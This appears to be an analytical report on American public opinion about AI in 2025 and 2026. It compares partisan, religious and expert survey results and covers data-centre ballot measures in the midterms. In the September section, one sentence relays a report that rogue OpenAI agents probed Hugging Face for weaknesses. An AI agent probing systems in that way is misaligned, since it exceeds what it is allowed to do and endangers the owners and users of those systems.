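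The extinction figures come from an August survey in which YouGov let 1,128 people choose up to three causes from a list. More than half of Democrats used one of their choices on climate change, which left them fewer for AI, so the Republican lead on AI is weak evidence of which party feared it more. The 6-point difference is also within the margin of error of about 7 points, because the survey included only 406 Democrats and 286 Republicans. The contrast with climate change is much too large to be due to chance.

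Republicans in the same survey may have been divided. They were more likely than Democrats to feel negative about AI (43% against 34%) but also slightly more likely to feel positive (31% against 27%), while more Democrats were neutral. This would fit a party hearing both Sacks and Bannon. The evidence is weak, though, because the survey included dozens of comparisons and some would look interesting by chance.

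### A consensus, or two lines crossing

Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* described Pew's June result as part of "a rare consensus", and there was a good case for that reading. Several pollsters, using different questions, had found that majorities of both parties were worried about AI and favoured rules. Politicians who agreed on little else had twice defeated preemption. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* concluded that little or no regulation was a political nonstarter.

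The alternative is that Pew happened to ask its question when the two parties were about equally worried but moving in opposite directions. The main evidence for this is that worry had fallen among Republicans and risen among Democrats. If both parties had been responding to the same events, such as better chatbots or news of teenagers harmed by them, worry should have risen or fallen in both, as it rose in both after ChatGPT appeared. The difference points to a cause that affected the parties differently, and the change of president is the obvious candidate.

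Late in the year Fox News found that Democrats and liberals were more likely than Republicans and conservatives to want AI developed slowly and carefully, although majorities of every group did. This result and Gallup's are weaker evidence than they seem that the parties had switched places on worry about AI, because Democrats were already keener on regulating it when Republicans were more worried.

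Republican worry could also have fallen without anyone changing their mind about AI. Some voters changed party between 2023 and 2025, and those who joined the Republicans may have liked technology more than those already there. The party averages alone cannot rule this out, but Pew surveys a standing panel, so it could check by following the same respondents over time.

By the end of 2025, Republicans were no longer more worried than Democrats about AI in daily life, and the parties were far closer on AI than on climate change. The polls could not show how long this would last, and they gave much less evidence about belief in catastrophe than about everyday worry.

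If the gap kept moving at the pace of the previous 22 months, Democrats would be more worried than Republicans by about 9 points in June 2026. If the parties had reached a settled consensus, the gap would stay near zero. A survey as large as Pew's, with a margin of error of about 4 points on the gap, could distinguish these two outcomes. It could not distinguish a consensus from an incumbency effect that was already complete, because the gap would then also stay near zero until a Democrat won the presidency and Republicans became the more worried party again.

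## 2026: Democrats became the more worried party

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% of 3,488 adults surveyed on 22–28 June 2026 were more concerned than excited about AI, 2 points more than a year earlier. It breaks the answers down by age but not by party, so it does not show whether Democrats were 9 points more concerned than Republicans, as the earlier trend implied. Other 2026 surveys did compare the parties, and Democrats were more worried in almost all of them. The difference ranged from about 5 points on AI's overall effect on the country to more than 20 on whether it was developing too fast.

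### Trust changed sides first

On 17–23 February, Pew asked people how much confidence they had in the government to regulate AI effectively and in companies to develop and use it responsibly. It had asked the same questions in 2024, when Biden was president. According to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government fell from 70% to 61%, while the Democratic share rose from 54% to 74%. The Democratic share was 16 points below the Republican share in 2024 and 13 points above it in 2026.

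That reversal may have little to do with AI, since a new president had taken office. The change in views of AI companies is harder to explain that way, because the president does not run them. In 2024, 59% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans had little or no confidence in AI companies. By February 2026, the figures were 65% and 53%. The national figure was 59% in both years, so it does not show the change.

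In the same survey, 63% of all respondents thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that more people expected AI to have a negative effect on society than a positive one.

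The Annenberg Public Policy Center began its first 2026 survey on the same day as Pew and finished on 20 March. Democrats were much less satisfied than Republicans with the government's response to AI, but only slightly more pessimistic about the technology. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, a gap of 24 points. In the same survey, 45% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans expected AI's effect on the United States over the next ten years to be negative, a gap of 7 points.

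Democrats were also more likely to worry about their own jobs. Among people in work, 50% of Democrats worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours because of AI, compared with 32% of Republicans. Some of this 18-point gap could reflect the different kinds of work that Democrats and Republicans do.

### The same people, four months later

The Annenberg Public Policy Center repeated the core questions between 16 June and 19 July. Of the 1,320 people who took part, 1,241 had also answered in the spring, so chance differences in who answered have much less effect on the comparison. The party gaps barely changed. The gap on whether the government had done too little to regulate AI fell from 24 points to 22, and the gap on expecting a negative effect fell from 7 to 5. Each of the regulation gaps has a margin of error of about 7 points, so these declines are too small to be meaningful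 on their own. The results suggest that Democrats had moved ahead before the spring and did not move much further during it.

The survey asked the same people twice about AI's effect on the country, so it also gives some idea of whether people have real opinions about AI. The correlation between their two answers was 0.64, so most respondents seem to have held some view, though many did not hold it firmly.

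Opinion did move on one subject, the building of new data centres nearby. Opposition rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. The larger rise among Republicans suggests that opposition was not becoming a more Democratic cause.

### Company reputations and Trump's voters

In May, the Harris Poll published its annual reputation ranking of 100 highly visible companies. Axios reports that OpenAI's score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from 1 point in 2024. The partisan gaps for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok also widened. Anthropic's gap was 1 point, although it had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its AI for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Anthropic ranked 15th overall and OpenAI ranked 68th.

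A Republican who admires OpenAI may still fear what it is building, so the reputation ranking doesn't directly measure concern about AI risk. But partisan feeling seems to have attached to particular companies, perhaps those whose leaders people associated with Trump. If it had attached to AI in general, Anthropic should have shown a partisan gap too. In the same poll, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year.

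Trump's voters had not adopted his whole position. Politico's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) reported a May poll in which only 13% of people who voted for him in 2024 wanted the federal government to leave AI to the market. About three in four wanted the government either to regulate the industry strictly or to set broad principles for companies.

*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), a University of Wisconsin–Madison report published in June 2026, seems to contradict the other surveys, but the researchers surveyed their 2,519 respondents in October 2025. The report found that 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans thought AI would be very or extremely risky for society. This result is therefore best grouped with Pew's from June 2025, when the parties were also level. Democrats in the Wisconsin survey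 were also more willing than Republicans to have the federal government fund AI research (54% against 45%), which does not suggest that they had turned against the technology.

### The September dispute over slowing down

By mid-September, some of the people building the most advanced AI were asking for slower progress. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) names Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. According to Fortune, company leaders wanted time for government regulation to catch up. There was also alarming news about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. The Express Tribune reported, for example, that rogue OpenAI agents had looked for weaknesses in Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, two months before a major hack.

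Trump rejected a slowdown because he thought it would give China an advantage, and he dismissed the warnings about human extinction. When scientists and executives issued similar warnings in 2023, neither party's leader clearly opposed them. A Republican who followed the news in September 2026 knew that the president disagreed with the people asking for a pause.

Politico's pollster, Public First, interviewed 2,064 adults online on 13–15 September, during this argument. It found that 17% thought advanced AI was almost certain to destroy humanity eventually, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. News reports described these groups, 63% in total, as seeing a real possibility of destruction. They included 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of those who voted for Trump. If the poll included about 700 voters for each candidate, the margin of error on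 the 10-point difference is about 5 points before weighting. So Harris's voters were probably more worried about catastrophe, but most of Trump's voters shared the worry after he had dismissed it.

The two groups disagreed somewhat more about what to do. Among Harris voters, 58% thought that AI was already good enough and that companies should pause development, compared with 44% of Trump voters. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that Trump voters were especially keen to stay ahead of other countries, and that the public was split on whether to slow down if this meant falling behind. So a Trump voter could believe the warnings and still oppose a pause, for the reason Trump had given. About half of respondents thought AI leaders sincerely believed that the technology could kill everyone, while only 26% thought they were trying to make their products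 seem more powerful or important.

A few days later, the parties looked much further apart. In a poll for The Economist on 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The AP-NORC poll that found a 22-point gap on whether AI was developing too fast ran on 24–28 September.

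Quinnipiac University polled adults for *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, and found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. Given four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

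National totals like these put some limits on how far apart the parties can be. Quinnipiac found that 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. If Republicans made up 30% of the sample, at least 53% of them must have been in favour, because even unanimous support from everyone else would account for only 70% of the sample. The same calculation doesn't show that most Republicans were among the 73% who worried about human survival, since nearly all of that group could have come from outside the party.

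There is little evidence that the September dispute created the party gap. Annenberg had already found gaps of more than 20 points on regulation in February and July. The public's overall view of AI's pace had also hardly changed. In Pew's February survey, 63% called it too fast, compared with 64% in AP-NORC's, though the pollsters offered different answer options. Quinnipiac found little change since March in the share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The dispute may still have hardened existing views, but testing that would have required asking the same people about a slowdown before and after Trump rejected one.

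### Wide gaps and narrow ones

In another September poll, the gap between the parties depended heavily on the question. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15–16 September, found that 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation in AI. With about 350 respondents from each party, the margin of error on this 7-point gap would be 6 points even before weighting, so the parties may hardly have differed. In the same survey, 86% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI policy, a gap of 68 points.

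The table sets out the main figures in order of the gap. The figures from The Express Tribune compare Harris voters with Trump voters.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is very or extremely risky for society, October 2025 (Eom and colleagues) | 49% | 47% | 2 | 0% |
| AI's effect on the US will be negative, June–July (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 41% | 36% | 5 | 0.3% |
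| Safety should come before innovation, September (*Trump and AI*) | 80% | 73% | 7 | 0.7% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity, September (The Express Tribune) | 70% | 60% | 10 | 1% |
| Little or no confidence in AI companies, February (Pew Research Center) | 65% | 53% | 12 | 1.5% |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI, February (Pew Research Center) | 74% | 61% | 13 | 2% |
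| Pause AI development, September (The Express Tribune) | 58% | 44% | 14 | 2% |
| Oppose new data centres nearby, June–July (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 69% | 54% | 15 | 2% |
| AI's effect on jobs will be negative, June–July (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 66% | 50% | 16 | 3% |
| AI is developing too fast, September (Labow) | 76% | 54% | 22 | 5% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI, June–July (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 80% | 58% | 22 | 6% |
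| The risks of AI are very serious, September (YouGov) | 53% | 29% | 24 | 6% |
| Disapprove of Trump's handling of AI, September (*Trump and AI*) | 86% | 18% | 68 | 46% |

The last row mostly reflects opinions of Trump. A Democrat who has never thought about AI policy can still answer the question, and will almost certainly disapprove. Republicans' weak support for him on AI is more surprising. While 77% of them approved of his performance as president, only 40% approved of his handling of AI, and 42% were not sure. Although 73% of Republicans wanted safety put first in AI, only 28% thought he did so.

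Questions about the pace of AI and its regulation don't mention Trump, but people who answer them are judging how things are going while he is in charge. Calling the pace "about right" means accepting the course he has defended. Questions about what the government "has done" call for the same kind of judgement, and Democrats usually want more regulation anyway.

The gap on seriousness is at least partly a result of counting only the most worried answer, which can show a wide gap between parties that mostly agree there is a problem. In addition to the 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans who call the risks very serious, suppose that another 32% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans (invented figures) call them somewhat serious. The gap would be 24 points on "very serious" but only 11 on "at least somewhat serious" (85% against 74%). Politico counted everyone who saw a moderate risk or worse,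 and found a gap of 10 points. YouGov and Politico may therefore have been measuring much the same difference of opinion, in which Democrats are more intensely worried and most Republicans are worried as well.

Labow found that similar shares of both parties called keeping AI under human control and protecting workers very important. The simplest explanation is that hardly anyone opposes these goals. About eight in ten adults called each one very important. Two equally large parties could average 80% and still differ by as much as 40 points, with all of one party and 60% of the other choosing that answer. The parties therefore do agree on these goals, but a politician can endorse human control of AI without supporting any particular law.

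The parties differed again on goals already associated with one side. Republicans were more likely to give high priority to economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats to limiting environmental harm. Promoting innovation mattered about equally to both. In mid-September, PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported that Americans had become more concerned over the past year about AI's effect on the environment. But "unified" overstates the parties' agreement about that effect. In Annenberg's summer survey, 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to be bad for environmental protection.

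### Which party people trusted on AI

Polls in 2026 gave conflicting results on which party the public thought would handle AI better, a judgment political scientists call issue ownership. On 15 September, Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll and called it the poll's only bright spot for the party. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* described the Democratic advantage as significant. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), registered voters preferred Democrats on AI by 42% to 29%. AP-NORC found a tie, with 23% trusting Democrats more, 21% trusting Republicans more, and a margin of error of about 4 points on the difference.

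Much of the disagreement between the polls comes from how easily respondents could decline to choose a party. In Quinnipiac's poll, people had to volunteer that there was no difference, and only 13% did. AP-NORC offered "neither" as an option, and 39% chose it. An NBC News poll in March had also offered alternatives to choosing a party, and most voters took one: 33% said neither party was good at dealing with AI and 24% said the parties were about the same, while 20% chose Republicans and 19% chose Democrats. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy.

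Counting only the people who picked a party makes the polls easier to compare. Of those people, 49% chose Democrats in the NBC poll, 53% in the April Fox News poll, 52% in AP-NORC's and 59% in Quinnipiac's. Quinnipiac's result is the outlier, and it may reflect voters' preferences in the election more than their views on AI. The same voters preferred a Democratic House to a Republican one by 51% to 39%, which gives Democrats 57% of those who chose. A party that owned an issue ought to do clearly better on it than it does overall. By that standard, Democrats owned health care, where they led by 24 points, but not AI.

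In its spring survey, Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better or worse than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought she would have done better. This 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. AI regulation also drew the most "about the same" answers, 24% overall and 22% in each party. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who worked on the survey, took this to mean the public was still waiting to see what politicians would do, and that either party could gain by persuading people it had the right approach.

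When a question names two presidential candidates, even the least divisive issue in the survey produces a gap nearly three times as wide as the one on whether AI is developing too fast. Voters wanted stricter guardrails on AI from whichever party would offer them. In Quinnipiac's poll, 71% preferred candidates who supported such guardrails.

### Data centres and the midterm elections

On 3 November, Democrats won control of Congress, and voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures about data centres, the large buildings full of computers that AI companies use to train and run their models. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that opponents of data centres won 40 of them. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a Bloomberg headline saying that a single town had voted in favour.

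Ohio had 21 of the measures and was the centre of the movement, according to *How Data Center Opponents Won the Election* (Gearino, 2026). *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists some of the results. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power, while Granville, Hubbard, Piqua, Upper Sandusky and Urbana banned them altogether. Upper Sandusky, Urbana, Piqua and Defiance are in counties that Trump carried easily in 2024, whereas Oregon, a suburb of Toledo, is in a county that Harris won. A Bowling Green State University poll in October had found that 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centre construction. In Illinois, a Democratic state, opponents of data centres won all seven contests.

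The results are good evidence that opposition to data centres crosses party lines, and they agree with the rise that Annenberg measured among both Democrats and Republicans. They are weaker evidence about fear of AI itself, because voters gave reasons such as water and electricity use, noise and the land the buildings take up. Someone who uses a chatbot every day could vote for a ban on those grounds. The 41 communities are also not typical of the country, since a measure is most likely to reach the ballot where opponents are already organized or a developer has proposed something large.

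In races between the parties, data centres were a more partisan issue. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, made them central to his Ohio Senate campaign, called his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers", and won. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that anger over data centres contributed to Democratic victories, and that groups spending money to speed up AI had trouble turning that money into wins.

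Democrats had an excellent year almost everywhere, so it is hard to say how much AI contributed. The AP Voter Poll, a survey of midterm voters in all 50 states, suggests that other causes mattered more. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) describes most voters as exhausted and exasperated by Trump. EconoTimes' *Four in 10 Voters Said Their Congressional Vote Was Meant to Oppose* (2026) reports from the same poll that about half of voters considered the cost of living and government corruption crucial to their choice for Congress. Data centres may have mattered partly as a cost-of-living issue, for voters who blamed them for higher electricity bills.

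The more distant dangers of AI probably changed few votes. Even among voters who told The Argument in early summer that AI was likely to make humanity extinct, more than nine in ten did not include AI in their top two issues.

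## Religious belief and views of AI risk

Religion could work against the party gap on AI. About eight in ten white evangelical voters chose Trump in 2024, and frequent churchgoers generally lean Republican. Yet Pope Leo XIV, the Southern Baptists and some evangelical supporters of Trump have urged caution about AI. If devout Republicans listen to them, Trump should find it harder to persuade his voters that faster development is safe.

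Religiosity, or how large a part religion plays in a person's life, includes belief, attendance and denomination, and each might affect views of AI for a different reason. People who believe that God made humans in his image may object to machines that imitate humans. Churchgoers hear sermons and want the good opinion of friends in their congregation, which is the kind of social pressure Kahan describes. Denomination affects whose statements people hear. For example, a Catholic is more likely than a Baptist to learn what the Pope has written.

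### Are religious people warier?

In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 US survey, people with no religion were slightly more supportive of developing AI than religious people were. The analysis held party constant, so this difference did not arise merely because religious people were more likely to be Republicans. The pattern may extend beyond the United States, as *Religiosity and Attitudes towards Robots*, based on a global survey of 1,263 people, found that less religious people had more positive attitudes towards robots.

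*God or the Machine* (2026) reports two studies of the link between religiosity and attitudes to AI. The first, with a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans, found that more religious people were more anxious about AI. The second used more refined measures of religiosity and asked 411 religious Americans how far they saw AI as a threat. The more religious among them again had more negative attitudes. Because everyone in the American sample was religious, that study compares the very devout with the less devout, but does not compare either group with atheists.

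A statistically significant link can still be weak. In a simple random sample of 1,021 people, a correlation of about 0.06 is enough for significance but would account for only 0.4% of the variation in answers. With 411 people, the threshold is about 0.10, or 1% of the variation.

The American study also tested three possible explanations for why religious people dislike AI. One was moral progressivism, roughly the view that moral standards should change with the times. The others were the belief that God created humans in his image and an aversion to "playing God". The study suggests that social identity and moral attitudes towards interfering with nature may help to explain the dislike.

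A mediation analysis multiplies two estimates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each extra point of religiosity goes with 0.5 more points of aversion to playing God. Suppose also that, among equally religious people, each extra point of this aversion goes with seeing AI as 0.4 points more threatening. The aversion then accounts for part of the link between religiosity and perceived threat, equal to 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2 points of perceived threat for each point of religiosity.

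The multiplication assumes that religiosity causes the aversion and the aversion causes the fear, but a one-time survey cannot show that order. The data could look the same if people who already dislike AI agree that scientists shouldn't play God because AI is the example that comes to mind. Another trait, such as a general unease about change, could also raise people's scores on all three measures. An experiment that changed one of the supposed causes would be better evidence. For example, researchers could ask religious people about AI after reminding only some of them of the belief that humans bear God's image.

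### Machines that might have feelings

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers about AI systems that could perceive and feel from their own point of view. Participants rated how religious they were from 1 to 7 and placed themselves on a left–right scale from 0 to 10, so the analysis could at least roughly separate religion from politics.

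Among the public, the more religious people were, the more they supported regulating such systems now and banning them. People further to the right were less supportive of regulating them now and more inclined to have governments do nothing. Religion and politics therefore inclined religious conservatives toward opposite views, as they would have to if religion slows party sorting. Religiosity had no significant relationship with the public's forecasts, so religious people's support for bans does not seem to come from expecting these machines sooner.

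Among the AI researchers, however, the more religious were more likely to think that governments should encourage the development of such systems. One possible reason is that people who choose to build AI have already reconciled the work with their faith, while religious people with stronger doubts choose other careers. Nationality could also explain the result. The researchers included people in China and Israel, and the analysis controlled for age, gender, politics and use of AI, but not for country. If religious researchers tended to come from countries that are more enthusiastic about AI, a difference between countries would look like an effect of religion.

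There is also a serious possibility that these results are due to chance. Dreksler and colleagues describe the analyses as exploratory and did not correct for the number of tests. Governance and risk alone involved 140 tests, covering 14 statements, five personal traits and two samples. At the usual 5% threshold, about seven would appear significant even if none of the traits mattered. Each participant saw only half of the statements, so the result on bans comes from no more than 357 members of the public and the result on encouragement from about 254 researchers. Only 6.2% of invited researchers took part.

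Support for a ban on machines with feelings is also narrower than caution about AI in general. Fear may explain some of that support, since 59% of the public thought such machines would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without feelings. But a religious person could support a ban because making a being that can suffer seems wrong, even if it poses no danger to anyone.

### What churchgoers worry about

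Polls of American churchgoers are mostly about AI in religious life. Christianity Today reports that 61% of Protestant churchgoers surveyed by Lifeway Research, an evangelical polling organization, were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity. The figure was 67% among those with evangelical beliefs and 55% among those without. It was 64% among Presbyterian and Reformed churchgoers, 62% among Baptists and 48% among Methodists.

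Party alone is unlikely to explain the 12-point difference between churchgoers with evangelical beliefs and other churchgoers. Those with evangelical beliefs are probably more Republican, but Lifeway Research's *American Churchgoers Sept 2025 AI Report* (2026) gives the date of the survey, and the two parties were about equally worried about AI at that time. However, evangelicals may care more about anything that could change Christianity. Someone can worry that a chatbot will mislead believers without having an opinion on whether AI could escape human control.

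Churchgoers' views on pastors using AI to prepare sermons differed less by attendance than by evangelical belief. Christianity Daily's *3 in 5 Churchgoers Concerned About AI's Impact on Christianity* reports that 42% of weekly attenders accepted this use, compared with 48% of those who attended less often, a gap of 6 points. The gap between people with and without evangelical beliefs was 9 points. The survey covered only churchgoers, so it cannot show how they differ from people who don't attend church.

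Barna Group, another Christian polling organization, found that practicing Christians generally trusted AI more than non-practicing Christians did. Barna defines practicing Christians as those who call their faith very important and have been to church in the past month. Its *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* draws on an online survey of 1,514 American adults in November 2025 and another of 442 Protestant pastors that December. Yet according to Christianity Daily's *Half of Practicing Christians Trust AI for Spiritual Growth*, 83% of practicing Christians worried that AI could misinterpret Scripture, compared with 74% of all adults.

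A researcher quoted in Christian Daily's *Most pastors, practicing Christians worry about AI replacing God* called the combination "genuinely confounding". Zheng et al. (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, expect it, arguing that religious people can be both wary of chatbots and open to them. In another Barna study, about 60% of church leaders used AI for personal purposes at least a few times a month. A single score for how positive someone is about AI would hide this combination, because a person who uses a chatbot to study the Bible but fears that it will get the Bible wrong might score as neutral.

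### Warnings about dignity and warnings about control

Religious leaders have expressed two worries about AI. The more common is that people will use it in ways that damage human dignity, work or family life. The other is that humans will lose control of it. The difference matters politically because a government can respond to the first by protecting children and workers without slowing AI development, whereas the second is a reason to limit how capable the systems become.

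Early religious statements on AI were mostly about dignity. The Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics with Microsoft and IBM in February 2020, and Jewish and Muslim leaders signed it in January 2023. Its principles include transparency, impartiality and privacy. In June 2023 the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, adopted a resolution on AI. It called for "the utmost care and discernment", according to Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies*, and also welcomed "unprecedented opportunities for advancement". The Baptist Paper's *SBC messengers adopt historic resolution on the ethics of AI* (2023) reports a spokesperson's claim that no national denomination had made such a statement before.

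Southern Baptist resolutions are not binding, but a former head of the denomination's ethics commission calls them a serious indicator of where its consensus lies in The Christian Post's *So. Baptist Convention makes official statement on dangers of AI* (2023). He also says that delegates overwhelmingly approved the AI resolution. But the delegates were committed enough to attend a national meeting, and their vote doesn't show how many ordinary Baptists agreed with the resolution or had even heard of it. Baptist Messenger (2026) reports that delegates at the 2026 meeting affirmed the importance of in-person church amid the growth of technology, which is a concern more about community than about catastrophic risk.

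In May 2025 Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, evangelical leaders who had advised Trump, wrote to him supporting American leadership in AI but opposing autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control. A loyal Republican could share their worry about losing control of AI without opposing the president. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, signed the October 2025 statement against building superintelligence, as did Steve Bannon.

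Pope Leo, the first American pope, has made AI a main theme of his papacy. On 25 May 2026, in a speech presenting his first encyclical, a formal letter on church teaching, he said that AI "needs to be disarmed" and compared this with the Church's long campaign for nuclear disarmament (Holy See Press Office, 2026). His examples were algorithms that use prejudiced data to deny people health care or jobs, although the nuclear comparison suggests a danger to everyone. According to Gioino's *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'* (2026), he told Catholic legislators in August that AI threatened the family.

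Pope Leo has also addressed the pace of AI development, which was argued over in September, when Trump rejected a slowdown. Wysocki's *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'* (2026) notes that Leo was talking about a pause long before then. On 30 October he told AI researchers that the "most urgent" task was to identify international institutions that could put ethical principles into practice, according to Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race* (2026). On 2 December he urged Nobel Peace laureates to help make AI an instrument of peace, Catholic Standard's *Pope Leo XIV urges Nobel laureates* reports.

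A Republican who shares the concern about families can still support President Trump. His December 2025 order against state AI laws, for example, made an exception for child safety. Supporting him is harder for someone who agrees with the Pope about international institutions, because the administration describes AI as a race for American dominance.

### Devout Republicans

Even if religion makes people more worried about AI, it may do little to narrow the gap between the parties, because both include religious people. Suppose that half of Republicans and 30% of Democrats are devout, and that being devout adds 10 points to the share who are worried in either party. Religion then raises worry by 5 points among Republicans and 3 points among Democrats, narrowing the gap by only 2 points. Being devout would have to add 50 points to narrow the gap by 10.

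Religion would narrow the partisan gap more if it mainly influenced Republicans, perhaps because their religious leaders were telling them something their president was not. In the same example, an effect of 10 points among devout Republicans alone would narrow the gap by 5 points. It is uncertain whether religious leaders have this kind of influence. The Southern Baptists' *2026 Proposed Resolutions* (2026) included a call for members to refuse to take their primary identity from political affiliation, which suggests that the drafters thought some members did.

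The closest precedent, Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical on climate change, is discouraging. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026) compares Leo's letter with what Francis did for climate change. Republicans were no more likely to tell Gallup in 2026 that warming had begun than they had been in 2010, before Francis's encyclical. Nan Li and colleagues, in *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?* (2016), found that conservative Catholics who had heard of the encyclical tended to regard Francis as less credible on climate, which seems to be how they resolved the conflict between his position and their party's.

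However, Francis was speaking about an issue that had divided the parties for more than a decade, so Republicans could easily recognize his message as the Democrats'. In 2026 many Republicans were still unsure about Trump's handling of AI, so they may have been more willing to listen to Leo. The Institute for Family Studies has since tested voters' reactions to quotations about AI, including one from the Pope.

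Leo's encyclical came between the Annenberg Public Policy Center's two surveys of 2026. The share of Republicans who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by 5 points between the surveys, and the share of Democrats rose by 3. Republicans became no more likely to expect AI to harm the country. These figures don't rule out an effect on Catholics. If one Republican in five is Catholic, even a 10-point rise among Catholic Republicans would add only 2 points to the figure for all Republicans.

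A direct test would compare devout Republicans with other Republicans on the same question about AI. If the two groups were equal in size, a poll would need about 725 Republicans to detect a 10-point difference, allowing for the usual effects of weighting. AP-NORC's September poll of 2,140 adults was about large enough, but it could be used for this test only if it also asked people how often they attend religious services.

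## Occupation, technical knowledge and use of AI

People who build AI or use it every day have reasons for welcoming or fearing it that have little to do with political party or religion. They may understand it better than most people, earn a living from it, or enjoy new technology. AI experts and the American public disagree about AI more than Democrats and Republicans do, though mainly about its benefits.

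Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and, between August and October, 1,013 people in the United States who had presented or published work at AI conferences. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 15% of these experts and 51% of the public were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. No 2026 poll found a party gap on AI's pace or risks as wide as this 36-point difference.

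Two other surveys found researchers more positive. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,260 researchers worldwide in mid-2024 and compared their answers with those of the British public in an official 2023 survey. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compared 76 people who work on AI with 212 who do not, most of them European. It recruited many of them through university mailing lists and Reddit, so its percentages are the least reliable in the table.

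| Answer | AI experts | Public | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (McClain and colleagues) | 15% | 51% | −36 |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years (McClain and colleagues) | 39% | 64% | −25 |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI (McClain and colleagues) | 70% | 66% | 4 |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly (McClain and colleagues) | 55% | 59% | −4 |
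| AI's risks outweigh its benefits (O'Donovan and colleagues) | 9% | 28% | −19 |
| AI's effect on society is negative (Loakman and Lin) | 46% | 83% | −37 |

Like the public, most of the experts Pew surveyed worried more that government regulation of AI would not go far enough than that it would go too far (56% of experts and about six in ten of the public). The experts also differed by gender, with 63% of men but only 36% of women expecting AI to be good for the country.

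Even the 36-point difference explains little of the disagreement among Americans in general, because so few of them work on AI. If one adult in a hundred were an AI expert, the difference would account for about 0.5% of the variation in the public's answers (0.01 × 0.99 × 0.36² / 0.25).

### What researchers think about catastrophe

O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to name their single biggest worry about AI. Only 3% named extinction or a similar catastrophe, while 11% named deliberate misuse and 9% misinformation. This is good evidence about priorities but weak evidence about how likely researchers think a catastrophe is. Someone who sees a one in twenty chance of human extinction might still answer "misinformation" because it is already happening.

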